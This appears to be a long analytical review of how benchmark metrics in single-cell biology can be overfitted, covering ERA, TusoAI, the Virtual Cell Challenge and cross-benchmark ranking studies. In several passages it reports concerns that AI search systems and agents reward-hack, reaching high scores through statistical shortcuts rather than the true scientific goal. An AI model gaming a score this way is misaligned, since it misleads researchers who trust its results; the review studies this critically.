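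3. Reduce the corrected table to 100 principal components, which become the embedding.
4. For each cell, find the ten nearest cells in every batch separately, as BBKNN does.
5. Pool these candidates, keep the 50 closest, and link the cell to them in a graph.

ComBat removes differences that affect a whole batch in the same way, and the balanced search for neighbours then deals with the local differences that remain. The original BBKNN looks for neighbours in uncorrected principal components. ComBat first appeared in version 429 of 500. When Aygün and colleagues analysed the program, they found that the ComBat step was critical and that adding it also improved the published BBKNN package.

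Two of the three runs without advice also used ComBat, as did a run that was supposed to implement a different method, LIGER. A search for the highest average score could be expected to favour ComBat because it already led the leaderboard, but ComBat's position depends heavily on which metrics a benchmark uses.

The code shows two ways the winning method could distort the biology. It gives ComBat only the batch labels, so ComBat will also remove part of any difference that arises because the batches contain different mixtures of cell types. The BBKNN step assumes that the batches share cell types. When a type occurs in only one batch, its cells' candidate neighbours in other batches are all of the wrong type. Keeping only the 50 closest candidates discards many of these wrong neighbours when there are many batches, but with five or fewer batches they all stay in the graph.

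It is unknown whether either problem is serious in practice. The two isolated-label metrics should reflect some of the damage to rare types, but they account for only two thirteenths of the score.

The program also returns two outputs, an embedding and a graph. According to comments in the code, the embedding "will be directly evaluated by metrics like ASW, LISI, PCR", and scIB's metrics use the graph. This is legitimate, since the prompt contained the metrics. But if different metrics score different outputs, a high average does not guarantee that either output is good on its own.

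The comparison with the published BBKNN is hard to interpret because ERA's version returns an embedding, while the published version returns only a graph. ERA's version equalled or beat the published one on every dataset and on 11 of the 13 metrics, but the published version lacks 43 of its 78 values. A program that matched the average of the published version's available values and had none missing would score more than twice as high.

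It is unclear how much of ERA's gain over the published BBKNN arises in this way. Aygün and colleagues plot a comparison that uses only the values available for the published method and all three ERA runs, but they don't give a number for the gain. For BBKNN, this comparison can cover at most 30 values, because the weakest of the three runs obtained only 30. The 14% lead over ComBat is less susceptible to this problem because ComBat returns a corrected gene table, so all 13 metrics apply to it.

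### New data, old metrics

The experiment gives strong evidence against data overfitting. The test data came from other studies, included both human and mouse cells, and contained 87 times as many cells as the training sample. If ERA had only fitted random quirks of the 20,000 training cells, 40 of its programs probably would not have beaten every method on the leaderboard on these atlases.

Some information from the test data leaked into the experiment. Aygün and colleagues chose the starting methods partly by their OpenProblems scores. They also picked out the best of the 87 programs by its test score, so a little of its 14% lead is probably luck. Neither effect is large enough to explain the whole result.

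The experiment could not have detected metric overfitting, because the final test used the same formulas as the search. The language model could read the metrics' code, and ERA selected programs by their average score across those metrics. For instance, a program that gained from the nearest-cluster fault in batch silhouette during the search would gain again on any new atlas whose batches are nested within sites.

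Aygün and colleagues report no results for these programs on a metric outside the benchmark or on a biological task such as recovering a known rare cell type. The closest they come is a pair of two-dimensional maps of the Immune Cell Atlas, one of the six test datasets. The maps show the winner's output with cell types in separate clusters and batches well mixed. But the cell-type colours come from the labels, so the maps are not independent of the metrics. The best programs are public, so anyone can run them and calculate scGraph or another metric that played no part in the search.

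Another project with the same search algorithm shows that a model can score well without capturing the true mechanism. The project searched for models of neural activity in a simulated zebrafish brain. Without further guidance, the search produced models that predicted activity well but relied on what Aygün and colleagues call "statistical shortcuts". When the researchers supplied the circuit's wiring diagram, the search recovered the true mechanism. They could tell the difference because they knew how the simulation worked. In real single-cell data, no one knows with comparable certainty which differences between batches are technical.

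The risk also depends on how closely the score matches the goal. ERA's second main task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its average error over the 2024–25 season was 26, against 29 for the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. The score compares each forecast with the admissions that followed, which is the number a hospital planner wants to know. Held-out later weeks therefore test a forecast much more completely than held-out atlases test an integration method, because agreement with labels is only a proxy for biological accuracy.

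### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the anonymous referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. Referee 5, who reviewed the paper as a machine-learning specialist, warned that systems of this kind can exploit spurious correlations or engage in reward hacking (reaching a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose). The referee was concerned by the lack of discussion of these risks.

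The authors agreed that the risk is real. They said a human must examine the code and check that the scoring meets the stated standards, which they had done for the paper's examples. They also said they had kept the test data out of the optimisation, and gave the single-cell experiment as an example.

Both precautions are useful, but neither deals with a flawed metric. Reading the code would expose a program that secretly uses cell-type labels. It would not show whether ComBat erases a real difference between two groups of patients, because that depends on the data the code is run on. In the inspection that Aygün and colleagues published, experts found that 31 of 33 programs followed the method they were supposed to implement, but we can learn little from that about the biology in the output.

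Referee 9 focused on the single-cell task and argued that its labels are not a clear ground truth, because annotators define the cell types from clusters that other models produced. The referee added that integrating CELLxGENE data across patients probably removes real biological signal. A cleaner test would measure the same sample side by side on different platforms, since any difference would then be technical. The referee described these as problems with the benchmark in general, and accepted that ERA was "simply improving the metric it was directed to improve".

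The same referee considered the gains minimal for most of the 40 methods and modest for the best one. The referee would have preferred a completely new approach rather than a combination of two old ones. The published file contains no reply to this report.

Referee 1 pointed out that users of ERA must supply the score themselves, and that the paper did not explain how a scientist would design one. In response, Aygün and colleagues added a passage saying that inventing a suitable metric for an open-ended problem takes considerable expertise and creativity. In their example, from theoretical physics, they wanted an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings. The score measured how closely a proposed formula matched a precise numerical calculation at random parameter values, and the search found six solutions.

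The passage also describes metric design as iterative. In their earlier reply to the referee, the authors wrote more explicitly that a score needs revision "when the solution maximizes the metric but fails to meet the true scientific objective", which is a fair description of metric overfitting. The published passage uses the more general phrase "iterating when the goal is not reached" and leaves the user to revise the metric.

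The advice is sound, but it is harder to follow for integration than the physics example suggests. A formula that agrees with the numerical calculation everywhere is almost certainly right, so the score nearly defines success. A user who integrates tissue data has no such calculation, so they need evidence from outside the score to notice that they have not reached the goal. The single-cell experiment included no such evidence.

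The authors told Referee 3 that they had added a limitations section covering "the risk of reward hacking if the scorable metric is misaligned". The current preprint has no such section. Its discussion of risks is about how the system lowers the expertise needed for sophisticated work, including in dangerous fields.

### TusoAI and its three metrics

Turcan, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a similar system, *TusoAI*, at about the same time. TusoAI also has a language model rewrite programs to raise a score, but it organises the ideas differently. It summarises up to ten scientific papers on the task and turns them into categories of instructions, such as ways to model noise. In most steps, it draws a category at random and applies one of its instructions. If the score goes up, it multiplies that category's probability by 1.1 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

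TusoAI also guards against overfitting in a way that ERA does not. It groups similar programs together and, within each group, continues with the shortest program whose score is within 0.1% of the best.

Turcan and colleagues tested the system on six OpenProblems tasks, one of which was batch integration.

| | ERA | TusoAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the search | 20,000 training and 20,000 validation cells from a separate dataset | 5,000 cells from one OpenProblems dataset |
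| Data for the test | All six OpenProblems datasets | The other five OpenProblems datasets |
| Metrics | The OpenProblems set | Graph connectivity, cell-type silhouette, batch silhouette |
| Length of a search | 500 versions, about 7 hours | 8 hours |
| Result | 14% above ComBat | 0.83, against 0.71 for the best expert method |

TusoAI's and ERA's scores are not comparable, because TusoAI's comes from three metrics and ERA's from thirteen. Turcan and colleagues could not run ERA because its code was not public at the time, but they did test other AI agents. ChatGPT-Agent, a general-purpose product from OpenAI, also reached 0.83 on batch integration, and Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, reached 0.82. All three agents beat the expert method by a wide margin, so the three metrics may be easy to raise.

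The choice of metrics gives grounds for that suspicion. Two of the three are the silhouettes that Rautenstrauch and Ohler urge benchmarks to drop, and the organisers of the NeurIPS competition had found the third, graph connectivity, too easy to satisfy. None of them counts how many batches occur among a cell's neighbours, as iLISI does. On this task another agent, AIDE, kept proposing small variations on UMAP, a technique for drawing two-dimensional maps, which often show compact, separate clusters. Turcan and colleagues attribute this to the small steps that AIDE takes, but the silhouettes may have encouraged it too, because they reward compact clusters. AIDE still scored only 0.71, the same as the expert method.

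For another task, removing noise from single-cell data, Turcan and colleagues discarded one of the OpenProblems metrics because a program can game it just by giving less weight to genes with low activity. They also acknowledge that TusoAI relies on existing evaluations and shares any weaknesses these have.

One of their genetics case studies includes the kind of separate check that the integration task lacked. They used TusoAI to improve scDRS, a method that links diseases to types of cells. The new version detected over 40% more of the real associations in simulations. A method could do this by reporting associations too readily, so they also ran it on simulated data with no associations and confirmed its false positive rate stayed under control.

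A comparable check was possible for integration. Turcan and colleagues left out several of the OpenProblems metrics because calculating them for every new program would have slowed the search. The final test needs to calculate each metric only once per dataset, so it could have used most of the ten metrics that TusoAI never optimised as held-out metrics, with little extra computation. iLISI and cell-cycle conservation would have been especially informative because they don't depend on cell-type labels.

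## The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

ERA and TusoAI each pursued an average score alone, whereas more than 1,200 teams competed publicly on a shared score in the Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, ran the contest, whose aggregate score combined three metrics. One of the three soon stopped mattering to almost all the teams, and the ten highest-ranked entries all had errors dozens of times larger than those of a trivial baseline.

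### Predicting what happens when a gene is silenced

Biologists often learn what a gene does by silencing it and watching how the cell responds. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) blocks a chosen gene so that the cell copies much less of it into RNA. Single-cell sequencing then shows which other genes have become more or less active. Silencing one gene is one perturbation. Its effect is the difference between the perturbed cells and control cells, which went through the same procedure with no gene targeted.

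Testing every gene in every kind of cell would cost too much, so Arc Institute asked whether a model could replace the experiment. It silenced 300 genes in a line of human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received the results for 150 genes. A live leaderboard scored their predictions for another 50, and the last 100 decided the final ranking. Each team submitted a table of simulated cells, with values for about 18,000 genes, and a set of control cells. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, from Arc Institute, reports over 5,000 registrations and over 300 final submissions. The prizes for the top three places were $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000.

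### Three metrics and one score

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured values over all genes. To compute it, the scoring software first averages all cells with the same perturbation into one profile, called a pseudobulk.

The differential expression score (DES) measures how well a prediction recovers the list of genes that respond to a perturbation, which is what biologists usually want from such an experiment. The software runs a Wilcoxon rank-sum test on every gene to list those that differ between perturbed cells and controls, once for the real cells and once for the predicted ones. DES is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on the real list. If the predicted list is longer than the real one, only the genes with the largest predicted changes count, up to the length of the real list.

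The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether predictions for different perturbations can be told apart. For each perturbation, the software calculates the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences over all genes) from the predicted effect to every real effect in the test, then ranks the real effects from closest to farthest. The score is 1 if the correct effect is closest and about 0 if it is farthest, and guessing averages about 0.5. With 100 perturbations, a prediction whose correct effect ranks tenth scores about 0.91.

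PDS exists because of a weakness in metrics like MAE. Most perturbations change few genes, so a model that predicts the same average response every time has a small error but reveals nothing about any particular gene. giovannipalla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* traces the score to PerturbBench, an earlier benchmark whose developers wanted to detect such models. Arc similarly expected the metrics to cover one another's weaknesses. For example, a model that always lists the commonly affected genes might score reasonably well on DES, but its PDS would be no better than chance.

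To combine the three, Arc compared each with a baseline that predicts the average training effect for every perturbation. nathanlapierre731428, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, a participant's account, gives the rule. For DES and PDS, the scaled value is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and for MAE, where lower is better, it is

(baseline − error) / baseline.

Values below 0 are set to 0, so submissions lost nothing for scoring worse than the mean, as Arc's wrap-up confirms. The total is the unweighted average of the three scores, usually quoted out of 100. According to lcmchris in *A little foray into the virtual cell challenge*, the baselines on the leaderboard data were 0.106 for DES, 0.514 for PDS and 0.027 for MAE.

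The rule reproduces the total of an entry that claudiachu99, in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, describes in detail:

| | Entry | Baseline | Scaled | After clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 0.239 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| PDS | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| MAE | 0.157 | 0.027 | −4.81 | 0 |
| Mean | | | −1.55 | **0.053** |

The entry scored 5.3 on the leaderboard. Its error was nearly six times the baseline, but because of clamping, an error of 0.028 would have given the same total. Without clamping, the total would have been −155.

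### A metric that almost nobody could use

Clamping a metric at the baseline does little harm if good methods usually beat the baseline, because a worse value then still lowers their score. On MAE, however, Arc reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline. The values for single genes contain so much technical noise that the average response, which served as the baseline, is very hard to improve on. Once a team's MAE was above the baseline value of 0.027, any gain in DES or PDS raised its overall score, however much its MAE grew.

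Arc originally promised "minimum thresholds on all metrics" to discourage models that did well on one at the expense of the others. It did so in the commentary announcing the contest in the journal *Cell*, which yuntaozhang999 reposted in *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025*. In the contest, however, models that fell below a baseline were not disqualified and lost no points. When participants complained, the organisers replied on the contest's Discord forum, in a message that lcmchris quotes, that this was a design choice, because a model could be worse than the baseline on one metric and still outperform on others. They conceded that "some top-performing models are not doing well at all on MAE", but thought the metric could still separate teams if somebody found a way to score better on it.

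This argument has some merit, because MAE has no upper limit. Without clamping, it would have outweighed the other two metrics, and the safest entry would have been a copy of the baseline. An MAE threshold exactly at the baseline would have excluded nearly everyone, but a looser one, such as twice the baseline, would have allowed honest attempts and ruled out what the leaders submitted. The winning entry's MAE was over 37 times the baseline, and nathanlapierre731428 reports that this was the lowest among the top ten. Without clamping, an error of that size would take at least 1,200 points off a total that cannot exceed 100, and all of the top 50 entries would have had negative totals.

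### Why enlarging a prediction raises PDS

Errors that large arose mostly because, under the L1 distance, multiplying every predicted change by the same large number often improves PDS. In a made-up example with four genes, the true changes are (4, 0, 0, 0) for perturbation A, the one to predict, and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the much weaker perturbation B. A model predicts that A raises all four genes equally, which is right only about the first gene.

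| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Closer | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.5 | B | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3.5 | B | 1.5 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 7.5 | B | 2 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 12 | 15.5 | **A** | 3 |
| (100, 100, 100, 100) | 396 | 399.5 | **A** | 99 |

The second row has the right total amount of change, 4 units, but still gives the wrong answer because B is so weak that it lies close to any modest prediction. Once each predicted value is at least as large as the real ones, the distance on every gene is the prediction minus the truth. The sum of the predictions is the same for A and B, so it cancels, and the comparison depends only on how much each perturbation really moves the genes in the predicted direction, which is 4 for A and 0.5 for B. That gap of 3.5 doesn't depend on the size of the prediction, so enlarging it further doesn't change PDS, while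 MAE rises from 1.5 to 99. The first row shows the opposite incentive, since predicting no change gives the lowest error of the five predictions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, derived the general result. As the scaling factor c grows, the difference between the distances from the prediction p to the true effect t and to another effect u approaches

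−[Σ sign(pⱼ)tⱼ − Σ sign(pⱼ)uⱼ],

summed over the genes j. Only the signs of the predictions are left. Genes with large real changes count most.

In a test on real data, they also took the measured effects of 115 perturbations in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and used them unchanged as predictions for the same perturbations in Arc's stem cells, over 7,581 genes. PDS was barely above 0.5 with the L1 distance, but close to 0.8 with cosine similarity, which compares direction alone. Rescaling each prediction to the true total size left the L1 version near 0.5, as in the second row of the table. But as they multiplied all the predictions by an increasing factor, PDS climbed steeply and then levelled off.

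Under the contest's formula, raising PDS from the baseline to 0.8 adds almost 20 points out of 100, nearly four times the total score of the entry worked out above, even though multiplying by a constant adds no biological knowledge.

Liu and colleagues deny that this amounts to hacking the metric. They argue that distances in many dimensions inevitably mix size with direction, and that scaling only moves the score towards a measure of direction. They add that total effect sizes are hard to predict because they depend on how well the gene was silenced and on routine preprocessing. Liu and colleagues had a stake in the argument, since they finished third with a method that used such scaling. But their scores did reflect real information, because PDS stays around 0.5 at any scale if the predicted signs are unrelated to the truth. If a team multiplies everything by one known factor, a user can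 also undo the scaling by dividing by that factor.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest either defining PDS by cosine similarity or keeping L1 distance but fixing the size of each prediction first. They consider the second option stricter, because cosine PDS can be high even when predictions only slightly resemble the truth.

### How teams raised DES

The entry with 5.3 points came from a student team that started with ideas about gene dependencies and then, in its own words, "went the hacking route". The students noticed two regularities in the training data. First, perturbations with many responding genes differed from the others in how many cells were sequenced and how many RNA molecules were counted per cell, and Arc supplied both numbers for the test perturbations too. Second, largely the same genes responded each time. Some genes, mostly ones that are highly active in control cells,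 responded in up to about 100 of the 150 training perturbations.

So the students used a linear regression on the two numbers to predict how many genes, K, would respond. They took the K most active genes in the controls, shifted them by amounts estimated from the training data, and left the rest unchanged. The method did not take into account which gene had been silenced. It still more than doubled the baseline DES, while PDS stayed at chance level, at 0.519, as Arc had predicted in its commentary for models of this kind.

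Other teams found quicker ways to raise their scores. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes a forum in turmoil that autumn after participants discovered that transforming their data could multiply their scores. In some cases, transformed random data beat the top models. Two of the leading entries were named "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion".

One trick was to submit control cells as raw counts and perturbed cells as logarithms. Almost every gene then appears to respond, and DES keeps only the genes with the largest changes. Because taking logarithms shrinks large numbers most, these are the highly active genes, which often respond in the real data. The organisers changed the scoring software to reject such mismatched submissions.

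claudiachu99 then thought of a way around the check. A team could set its control cells to almost 0 and submit the average real control cell as the prediction for every perturbation. On the training data this gave a DES of 0.32, a PDS of 0.52 and an MAE of 0.026, for a total of 10.19. The idea came too late for the leaderboard, so nobody knows what it would have scored there. As a null method it is very informative, because it contains no prediction about any perturbation. The participants' accounts mostly blame the clamping of MAE, and nathanlapierre731428 calls it the biggest mistake. Yet this entry's MAE is as good as the baseline's, so a penalty on MAE would not have touched it. It works because entrants supplied their own controls, and because DES has no minimum size of change, which most analyses of real experiments require.

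A DES of 0.32 is not far below what a repeat of the experiment would probably score. nathanlapierre731428 split the cells of each perturbation into two halves, scored one half as a prediction of the other, and got only about 0.39. For weak perturbations, most of the supposedly responding genes were noise, often genes with almost no activity that a stray molecule had pushed up the ranking. Halving the cells makes the test less sensitive, so the real ceiling may be a little higher. A prediction as good as a repeat of the experiment would have earned roughly 11 of the 33 points that DES nominally offered, compared with 8 for the students' null method.

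Some of the movement on the leaderboard came from a scoring error rather than teams' tricks. Until early October, a misplaced absolute-value operation made PDS compare only the sizes of changes in gene expression, not their direction. When the organisers corrected it, one of the students' other entries dropped from 9.4 to 5.8, although its predictions had not changed.

### The winners and the organisers' defence

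The winning team, from the company BioMap, trained its network on a loss that summed PDS, DES and a small amount of MAE. The network combined a pretrained single-cell model with information about proteins and data from published experiments. The team found that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on DES and MAE. It therefore added two inputs: how often each gene responds in the training data and how active the gene is on average. These are close to the regularities that the students exploited, but BioMap used them reasonably, to supplement predictions that differed between perturbations.

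Xi Peng of Sichuan University came second with a plain fully connected network and an openly metric-driven approach. Peng observed that PDS counted roughly twice as much as DES, although the mean weights them equally. Because their baselines differ, a raw gain of 0.01 becomes 0.01/0.486 = 0.021 on PDS but 0.01/0.894 = 0.011 on DES, a ratio of 1.84. By the same calculation, reducing the MAE by 0.01 would have gained 0.37 for a team that had already reached the baseline.

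TransPert, Liu and colleagues' third-place method, pools measured effects from other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines. It then predicts which genes will respond significantly and multiplies the result by a factor chosen to maximise PDS on held-out training data.

In its wrap-up, Arc Institute says the effect of scaling on PDS "isn't a bug per se" and reflects the geometry of high-dimensional data. That is fair, since scaling helps only predictions with informative signs. Arc Institute adds that knowing how the metrics behave was not enough, because teams still had to capture real biological signals to succeed on DES and reach the top. But PDS was the metric that required some knowledge of individual perturbations. The students reached a DES of 0.239 without using the identity of the silenced gene, and 0.32 on the training data without predicting anything.

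Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* also partly defends the metrics. Turbine, a company that simulates cells, came 15th with a regression on pseudobulk profiles. It argues that Arc's metrics capture different sides of a prediction and were a reasonable first attempt, "not nearly as flawed as portrayed", because nobody has agreed on a single purpose for such models. Turbine would rather test the models on outcomes that matter in use, such as whether cells survive. The outcome was still poor by the contest's own standard. Arc wanted a model that could replace an experiment, and predictions with 37 times the baseline error cannot do that until someone rescales them. Arc acknowledges that models do not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all the metrics.

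### The Generalist Prize

Arc noticed during the contest that MAE no longer influenced the leaderboard. Changing the score midway seemed unfair to the participants, so it added a separate Generalist Prize of $100,000. It took the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original metrics and ranked them on each of seven metrics. The best average rank won. Besides DES, PDS and MAE, the seven included the following:

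- the Pearson correlation between predicted and real changes
- the Spearman (rank) correlation between predicted and real fold changes
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out the responding genes
- the Spearman correlation between predicted and real effect sizes, which shows whether a model can tell strong perturbations from weak ones

Under this rule, a large MAE lowers an entry's ranking, and multiplying every prediction by a constant does not improve a Pearson correlation. The late announcement also helped, because most teams had already built their models around the leaderboard.

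A team from Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won with a generative model called go-with-the-flow. The team pretrained it on about 7 million cells and then adapted it to the stem cells. Four of the team's eight members had also worked on PerturbBench, where PDS originated, so they knew that metric unusually well. Simple models did well here too. Turbine's regression moved up from 15th to third, and nathanlapierre731428's kernel ridge regression went from 38th to 10th and had the best Pearson correlation.

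The prize was meant to correct the leaderboard score but still depended on it, because only the top 50 teams were eligible. A team with careful, correctly sized predictions could not win if it came 51st. All 50 eligible entries would have had negative totals without clamping. Turbine also found that one of the new metrics, Arc's precision-recall metric, gave unexpectedly high scores to pseudobulk predictions, which Turbine had submitted.

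### What changed in 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) concludes from the first contest that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". The second contest opened in August 2026 with a harder task and a new score.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | One line of embryonic stem cells | Six cell lines from different tissues, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking |
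| Perturbation data from the tested cells | 150 perturbations | None, only unperturbed cells |
| Final test | 100 silenced genes | 300 silenced genes in each of three lines |
| Metrics in the score | 3 | 6 |
| Distance in PDS | L1 | Cosine |
| Scaled value of 0 | Average training effect | Average response |
| Scaled value of 1 | Perfect prediction | A repeat of the experiment |

The documentation of the new scoring software, *cell_eval2*, lists the six metrics. One is PDS, and another measures the error in the expression profile, corrected for sampling noise. Two test whether genes change in the predicted direction and how far down the gene list this holds. The last two compare the sets of responding genes and the sizes of their changes.

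Several of these changes repair specific faults. Multiplying predictions by a constant no longer affects PDS, and it worsens scores on the two metrics that measure size. The upper end point is now a repeated experiment, so no metric has a ceiling at a third of its nominal range. The benchmark now compares the sets of responding genes using the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so padding the predicted list lowers the score. However, four of the six metrics come from the same statistical test of differential expression. In a plain mean they would have two thirds of the weight, and a weakness in that test would affect all four.

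Arc announced the results in November. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina, the sequencing company, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.3348, and X-team, from the drug company Xaira, scored 0.3263. The scores for second and seventh place differed by only 0.0198.

The top five teams all started from measured effects of the same perturbations in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. Such measurements existed for 298 of the 300 genes, which had already been silenced in two other widely used cell lines. Illumina could also draw on its own atlas of perturbations in more than 200 cell lines, and FlowState cleaned and combined 222 public datasets. Even Xaira, which has a large pretrained model, used earlier experiments to correct the model's output.

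The purpose of the new task was to predict how responses differ between cell types, and the models were weak at this. For the ten best models on the leaderboard data, Arc compared the predicted responses to silencing the same gene in different cell lines. Their similarity was between 0.77 and 0.89, against 0.55 in the real measurements, so the models understated the differences between cell lines. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, said at the award event that current models add little to looking up the result in another cell line.

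Illumina's winning model also did badly at predicting which genes change significantly, which the new score measures. In the leaderboard data, silencing a gene typically changed between 22 and 44 others significantly, but the model's median prediction was about 500. Even if a list of 500 included all 44 real genes, its Jaccard index would be below 0.09. X-team predicted between 122 and 136. Illumina evidently made up the loss on other metrics, which averaging allows. Its lead of 0.105 was large by the contest's standards.

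Further down the leaderboard, small technical choices could change a team's rank. Teams predict an average response and then generate individual cells from it. DeepTech, citing Arc's analysis, reports that the method of generating the cells could move the final score by 0.004 even with the averages unchanged. Third and fourth place were about 0.002 apart.

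## How the choice of metrics and weights changes the winner

Aygün and colleagues measured ERA's 14% lead against ComBat, the best published method on OpenProblems if scANVI is left out. In an older benchmark (Tran et al., 2020), ComBat did worse than the other four methods in the table below. *Cross-benchmark meta-analysis* (Mallona, 2026) compares these two benchmarks and a third, scIB, using the five methods included in all three.

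| Method | Rank in Tran | Rank in scIB | Rank in OpenProblems | Pooled rank, same rule for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| LIGER | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| fastMNN | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Scanorama | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| ComBat | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its average over the three pairs of benchmarks is −0.10. The disagreement comes from Tran, whose ranking correlates at −0.6 with scIB's and −0.3 with OpenProblems'. The rankings of scIB and OpenProblems, which share most of their metrics, correlate at 0.6. With only five methods, though, two random rankings would have a correlation of 0.6 or higher about 18% of the time.

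### One rule for three benchmarks

Mallona then re-ranked the five methods in all three benchmarks the same way, by ranking them on each of the four metrics the benchmarks share (ARI, silhouette, kBET and LISI) and averaging the ranks with equal weights. Agreement between the benchmarks rose to a level Mallona describes as moderate. The last column of the table shows the pooled results, in which ComBat drops to last place.

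Harmony leads the pooled ranking but not every benchmark. With equal weights, fastMNN comes first in both scIB and OpenProblems.

ComBat may rank high in OpenProblems partly because the benchmark includes variable-gene conservation, a metric that the common rule leaves out. Harmony, unlike ComBat, returns no corrected gene table, so it scores 0 on this metric for every dataset, which can lower its mean by up to 0.077.

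The three benchmarks use mostly different datasets, which could also explain some of the disagreement. The one overlap is a human pancreas dataset, which Tran and scIB each built from the same five studies. Harmony leads in both versions, but the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.46, even with the same four metrics and equal weights. LIGER comes second in Tran's version and ties for last in scIB's. Because the underlying studies are the same, Mallona attributes the difference to how each group prepared the data, ran the methods and computed the metrics.

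For each benchmark, Mallona also calculated the smallest change to a single weight that would change which method ranks first. All four weights start at 0.25.

| Benchmark | Leader with equal weights | New leader | Metric whose weight changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenProblems | fastMNN | Harmony | Silhouette | 0.11 |
| Tran | Harmony | LIGER | Silhouette | 0.24 |
| scIB | fastMNN | LIGER | LISI | 0.90 |

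In scIB, a weight of 0.25 cannot rise by 0.90 without exceeding 1, so changing one weight would not remove fastMNN's lead. In the other two benchmarks, the winner depends on how much weight the organiser gives the silhouette, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler advise against using in its unadjusted form.

These figures are indicative at best, because Mallona had to recompute the scIB and OpenProblems rankings from published scores and the analysis covers few benchmarks and methods. The common rule also changes the metrics, scaling and weights together, so the rise in agreement cannot be attributed to any one of them. Agreement also does not show that a ranking is right, because three benchmarks that share a faulty metric will tend to produce the same error.

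Scoring two benchmarks by the same rule can make their rankings differ more. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two leaderboards for AI agents that make software run faster, GSO and SWE-fficiency. Eight submissions appear on both, and the leaderboards order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. When the researchers rescored the GSO results with SWE-fficiency's rule, that number rose to 11.

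### Which choices matter most

In an averaged benchmark, the choice of metrics often matters more than their weights, but the weights can also change the winner. *BenchScope* (2026) applied 10,000 random sets of weights to a ranking of language models by their mean score on six tests. The top model changed in 12% of cases when the weights stayed close to equal, in 19% with moderate variation and in 63% with extreme variation.

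MMLU-Pro's results have a correlation of 0.96 with those of another test in the set. Removing MMLU-Pro hardly changed the overall order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The ranking can still serve as a rough guide to good models, but a company's claim to first place can depend on whether one test is included.

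Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, made a broader test on a benchmark that some of them had helped to run. It compares 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets. They varied four choices:

- the datasets: all 18, or one of eight subsets of 8 to 10, such as those with many patients or those with few (9 options)
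- the metric: one that also checks whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, or one that checks only whether patients are in the right order of risk (2 options)
- the value to fill in when a method fails to produce a result (4 options)
- the way to combine results across datasets: mean, median, mean rank or number of wins (4 options)

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings, each of which a researcher could defend. Eight of the 13 methods come first in at least one ranking, and four more reach second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, still reaches third. Ten methods are last or joint last at least once.

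In the study by Nießl and colleagues, the choice of metric and datasets had the largest effect. The method of combining results usually mattered less, and the treatment of failures least. They used only one metric at a time, so they did not test weights between metrics. Their result still fits with *BenchScope*, where the choice of tests also affected the ranking more than the tests' weights did.

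A model that uses only clinical variables still came first or second in about half of the rankings, while others rarely did. Many of the differences in performance were also small, and ranks make small differences look large. Nießl and colleagues caution that other benchmarks may be more stable.

Some influential settings are part of the metrics themselves. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) examines models of the kind that competed in the Virtual Cell Challenge, and varies how many responding genes the metrics take into account. For two metrics of how well a model detects these genes, the correlation between their model rankings (Kendall's) is 0.83 with 50 genes and 0.03 with 4,000. For two metrics of how well a model reproduces the measured values, the correlations are 0.77 and 0.66. Raising the number of genes can therefore change what an average of all four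 metrics rewards, even if the weights stay the same.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A benchmark's organiser has to choose metrics and weights. This becomes a problem when the author of a new method makes those choices after seeing which ones favour the method. An author who reports seven of the 13 OpenProblems metrics, for example, can choose among 1,716 sets. There may be good reasons for every custom version of the scIB score in the 2026 papers, but a reader cannot check when the authors chose it.

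Few researchers would deliberately try all the combinations, so Nießl and colleagues simulated a more believable process. A researcher starts from the published design and reconsiders one choice at a time, keeping whichever option suits a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 rankings this way, and another three came within one place of it. For 11 methods, this took no more than two changes.

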